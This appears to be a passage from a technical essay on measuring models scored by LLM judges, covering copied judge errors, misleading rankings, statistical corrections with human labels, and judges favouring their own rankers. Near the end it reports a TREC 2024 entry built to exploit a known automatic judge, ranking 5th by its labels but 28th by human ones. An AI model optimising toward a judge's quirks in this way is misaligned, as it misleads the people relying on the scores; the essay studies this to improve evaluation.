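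These bounds apply only to outputs like the ones in the audit. In this study, the student labels a fixed set of answers, so one agreement rate covers every student tested on that set. When the student writes its own answers and the judge grades them, each student has its own agreement rate. The judge might agree with people on 97.5% of answers from 36 older models but on far fewer from a new student that writes longer answers. In the reinforcement-learning example, the judge's agreement rate fell from 99.5% to 58% over ten rounds, so the possible error in the score grew from half a point to 42 points.

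### Measuring the copied-error rate

A developer can reuse the audit to measure c. The student labels the audited items, and the developer counts how often it gives the same wrong label as the judge on the items where adjudication found the judge wrong. The audited items must stay out of the student's training data, because a student can memorise individual labels, which would inflate c.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues don't report the student's accuracy on the 3,212 human-labelled answers, or how often it repeated the judge's errors. They say they have released the annotated data and the trained models, so others could calculate both figures.

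The estimate of c will be rough because the judge makes few errors. With 80 disagreements and c near 50%, the 95% interval is about 11 points on either side. This has little effect on the overall score, since an 11-point error in c moves A_H by only about half a point when r is 97.5%. It matters more within a group where the judge is often wrong. If the judge is wrong on 20% of long answers, the same error in c moves the student's score on them by 4.4 points.

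A high copied-error rate doesn't prove that the student learned the errors from the judge, because some items mislead any model. The matched training experiment helps separate the two causes. If the student trained on human labels gives the judge's wrong answer 60% of the time and the student trained on synthetic labels does so 65% of the time, most of the shared errors come from the items.

### Accurate judges, wrong rankings

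*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (ICLR 2025) shows that fairly accurate judges can produce misleading rankings. The researchers scored models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by how often their answers matched a judge's answers instead of the official ones. One judge, Llama-3 70B, answers 79% of MMLU correctly, but its labels put the ten best models on a public leaderboard in a very different order from the true one.

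In the other test, the judge was GPT-4, which is 84% accurate. The researchers corrected some of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet's answers to create two imaginary models, one 5% and one 10% more accurate than Sonnet. GPT-4's labels again gave a misleading ranking.

The researchers also prove that, for yes/no tasks, a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge is 84% accurate, and students A and B are right wherever the judge is right. A is 90% accurate overall and B is 95%. A student loses a point by the judge's labels each time it is right where the judge is wrong, so A scores higher than B.

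| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Matches the judge where the judge is right | 84% of all items | 84% of all items |
| Repeats the judge's error | 10% of all items | 5% of all items |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 94% | 89% |
| Copied-error rate | 62.5% | 31.3% |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that the error bounds of 1 − r for one model's score and 2(1 − r) for the gap between two models' scores also hold when the judge grades generated answers. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, so the judge would have to agree with humans on more than 99% of each model's answers to guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

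This is the worst case, and real errors partly cancel out. But a developer comparing a student with other models has reason to expect that they won't, since the student may share the judge's errors and the others may not.

### Correcting the score with human labels

A small set of human labels can correct the judge's score. Suppose a student has answered 10,500 questions. The developer picks 500 of the answers at random for people to label, and the judge grades all of them. It accepts 76% of the other 10,000. On the 500 labelled answers, the results are:

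| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: right | 342 | 18 | 360 |
| Human: wrong | 28 | 112 | 140 |

One correction uses the judge's error rates. Epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect screening test. The formula, used earlier to correct scores for each system, subtracts the false positive rate from the share of answers the judge accepts, then divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here the true positive rate is 342 / 360 = 95% and the false positive rate is 28 / 140 = 20%, so the estimate is (76 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 74.7%.

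The other repair, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate error rates. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It takes the judge's score on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the small set:

estimate = judge's score on the 10,000 + (human score − judge's score) on the 500

People accepted 72% of the 500 answers and the judge accepted 74%, so the estimate is 76 + (72 − 74) = 74.0%. When the student labels items instead of writing answers, the added term is the sample's value of (1 − r)(1 − 2c), so the method accounts for copied errors without anyone calculating c.

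A refinement is to take a weighted average of this estimate and the one from human labels alone, with the weights chosen to minimize variance. This gives a poor judge little weight. In the example, the prediction-powered estimate gets a weight of about 0.75.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 76.0% | ±0.8 points, but biased |
| 500 human labels alone | 72.0% | ±3.9 points |
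| Error-rate correction | 74.7% | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74.0% | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 73.5% | ±2.6 points |

The uncorrected score has the smallest margin because the judge graded so many answers, but grading more of them wouldn't remove its bias.

The error-rate correction works even if the labelled set has a different share of right answers from the full set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Those rates can change from one student to the next, so reusing rates from an earlier audit can make the estimate worse. If the judge had a false positive rate of 5% on a previous student's answers and the developer used that figure here, the estimate would be 78.9%, further from the human score than the uncorrected one. Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the judge's errors, but the human-labelled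 answers have to be a random sample of the same student's answers. Both methods therefore need new human labels for each new student.

### How many human labels a judge can save

In the example, 500 human labels and the judge's 10,000 verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 1,140 human labels would alone. How much the judge can help depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than n / (1 − ρ²) labels, however many answers the judge grades. The proof covers methods that use only the scores, not the content of the questions. In the example, ρ² is 0.59, so the limit is about 1,220 labels.

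The limit is lower when the student is very good. The paper shows that if the judge agrees with humans no more often than the student is correct, ρ² is at most one half, so the effective number of human labels can at most double. The judge then makes at least as many grading errors as the student makes mistakes, so its rejections are hard to interpret.

Suppose a student is 92% accurate, and the judge accepts 93% of its right answers and rejects 55% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with humans on about 90% of the answers, but most of the answers it rejects are right. Combining its labels with 500 human labels measures the student's accuracy at most about as precisely as 600 human labels alone would.

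High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If a student is right 94% of the time and the judge accepts a random 94% of its answers, the judge agrees with humans 89% of the time and reports the correct average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. The developer also can't know that the average is correct without human labels.

In the paper's experiments on MMLU, the judges more than doubled the value of human labels only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the value never doubled. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped, but the value still didn't double for models as good as the judge or better.

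The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, as is often the case when the judge checks answers against a reference. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the judge agreed with people on 97.5% of labels, and its student is probably about 87% accurate on passage questions. Scoring a student like this on 3,212 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 1.2 points. Adding a very large number of synthetic labels would cut it to about 0.5 points, the same as using roughly 14,500 human labels alone. A developer with a judge this accurate has little reason to report only the synthetic score, since the human labels from the audit are enough to correct it.

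### Circular evaluation

Circular evaluation means scoring a student with the judge that supplied its training labels, or with a closely related model. Document retrieval researchers have studied a similar problem, because language models now both rank search results and judge their relevance. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, warn that using the same model for both jobs would strongly bias the evaluation.

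Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested how LLM judges treat rankers that are also built on language models. They used search queries from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. For each query, a keyword method called BM25 found 100 passages, and different rankers put them in order. The researchers also built a "perfect" ranker that sorted the passages by their human relevance labels, and worse versions that swapped some of the best passages with the worst.

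They scored each ranking with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant results near the top of the first ten. The table shows some of their results on the 43 queries from 2019.

| Ranker | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, from human labels | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| FLAN-UL2, an open model from Google | 0.734 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
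| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.689 | 0.712 |

The perfect ranker scores far higher than the LLM-based rankers on the human labels. Both judges reverse that order, which Balog and colleagues take as clear evidence that LLM judges favour LLM-based rankers.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The perfect ranker uses the same human labels that score it, so it would probably also score lower if different people supplied the labels. The judges also raised BM25's score by about as much as they raised the language models' scores, 0.18 to 0.21. BM25 doesn't use a language model, so much of the increase seems to come from lenient judging. But the language models' scores had less room to rise, so equal gains may hide some favouritism.

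The results suggest that a model favours its own rankings. Gemini 1.5 Flash's lead over FLAN-UL2 was 0.013 by human labels and 0.019 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, but 0.047 with Flash itself as the judge. On the 2020 queries, people scored FLAN-UL2 slightly higher, while both Gemini judges scored Flash higher, by a larger margin when Flash was the judge.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. They turned eight rankers from three model families into judges and had each judge score all eight rankers and BM25. The judges rated the rankers they were made from highest, then other rankers from the same family, then the rest.

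These judges did well on the usual test, which checks whether a judge ranks search systems in the same order as people do. Agreement is measured with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings have a tau of 1. For the 60 systems submitted to TREC in 2022, one of the judges, Rank1-14B, reached a tau of 0.937 on one metric, higher than a leading GPT-4o judge called UMBRELA. A judge can therefore rank other people's systems well and still be biased towards its own, so a developer who plans to score a student with the judge that labelled its training data can't rely on a high tau from unrelated systems.

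Tau can also be high when a judge puts the best systems in the wrong order, because it counts every pair equally and pairs of very different systems are easy to order. Balog and colleagues found a tau of 0.60 to 0.87 between people and the three larger Gemini judges on the perfect ranker and its degraded versions. Tau fell to between 0.03 and 0.14 when they included the language models and BM25.

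A system built to exploit a known judge can rank much higher by that judge's labels than by human ones. At TREC 2024, the organisers of a track on retrieval for AI-written answers used UMBRELA to label documents automatically. Rahmani and colleagues report that Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz built an entry that followed the organisers' procedure for choosing and labelling documents. According to Balog and colleagues, it came 5th by the automatic labels and 28th by the human ones. Clarke and Dietz did this deliberately, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is for ordinary systems. But training a student on the judge's labels also pushes it towards whatever the judge labels relevant, even if nobody means to exploit the judge.

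Balog and colleagues warn about this loop but don't test it. Neither they nor Meng and colleagues trained one student on a judge's labels and an identical student on human labels, then scored both with that judge, so the size of the bias for students trained on a judge's labels remains uncertain.

Whether a judge ranks systems correctly also depends on the metric. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) built a Brazilian Portuguese test set from 14,469 documents issued by the country's federal audit court. Four experts graded 812 query-document pairs from 0 to 2, and three language models graded the same pairs with two prompts each. The models' grades were too high, with an average error of 0.46 to 0.66 points, and their kappa with the experts was only 0.32 to 0.53.

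Even so, the models often ranked 15 search systems in nearly the same order as the experts when the metric was NDCG@10 or MRR, which measures how high the first relevant document appears. Tau was often above 0.90, meaning that at most five of the 105 pairs of systems were in the wrong order, though the confidence intervals sometimes extended below 0.90. The models' rankings were sometimes closer to the experts' combined ranking than a single expert's was, even though each expert had contributed to the combined ranking.

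The models were less reliable for precision at ten, the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and recall at ten, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten. Generous grading may be part of the reason. If the judge accepts most plausible documents, many systems will have ten results labelled relevant, so their precision scores will be similar. Recall also depends on the total number of relevant documents, which a generous judge overstates. Fernandes and colleagues advise against using LLM judges for either metric.

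A developer can reduce the cost of human labels by collecting only those that affect the comparison. Suppose the developer compares the precision at ten of two students, one trained on synthetic labels and one on human labels. Documents in both students' top ten add the same amount to both scores, so people only need to label documents that appear in only one list. If the lists share seven documents on average, that is six labels per query instead of thirteen, or 600 for a test of 100 queries.
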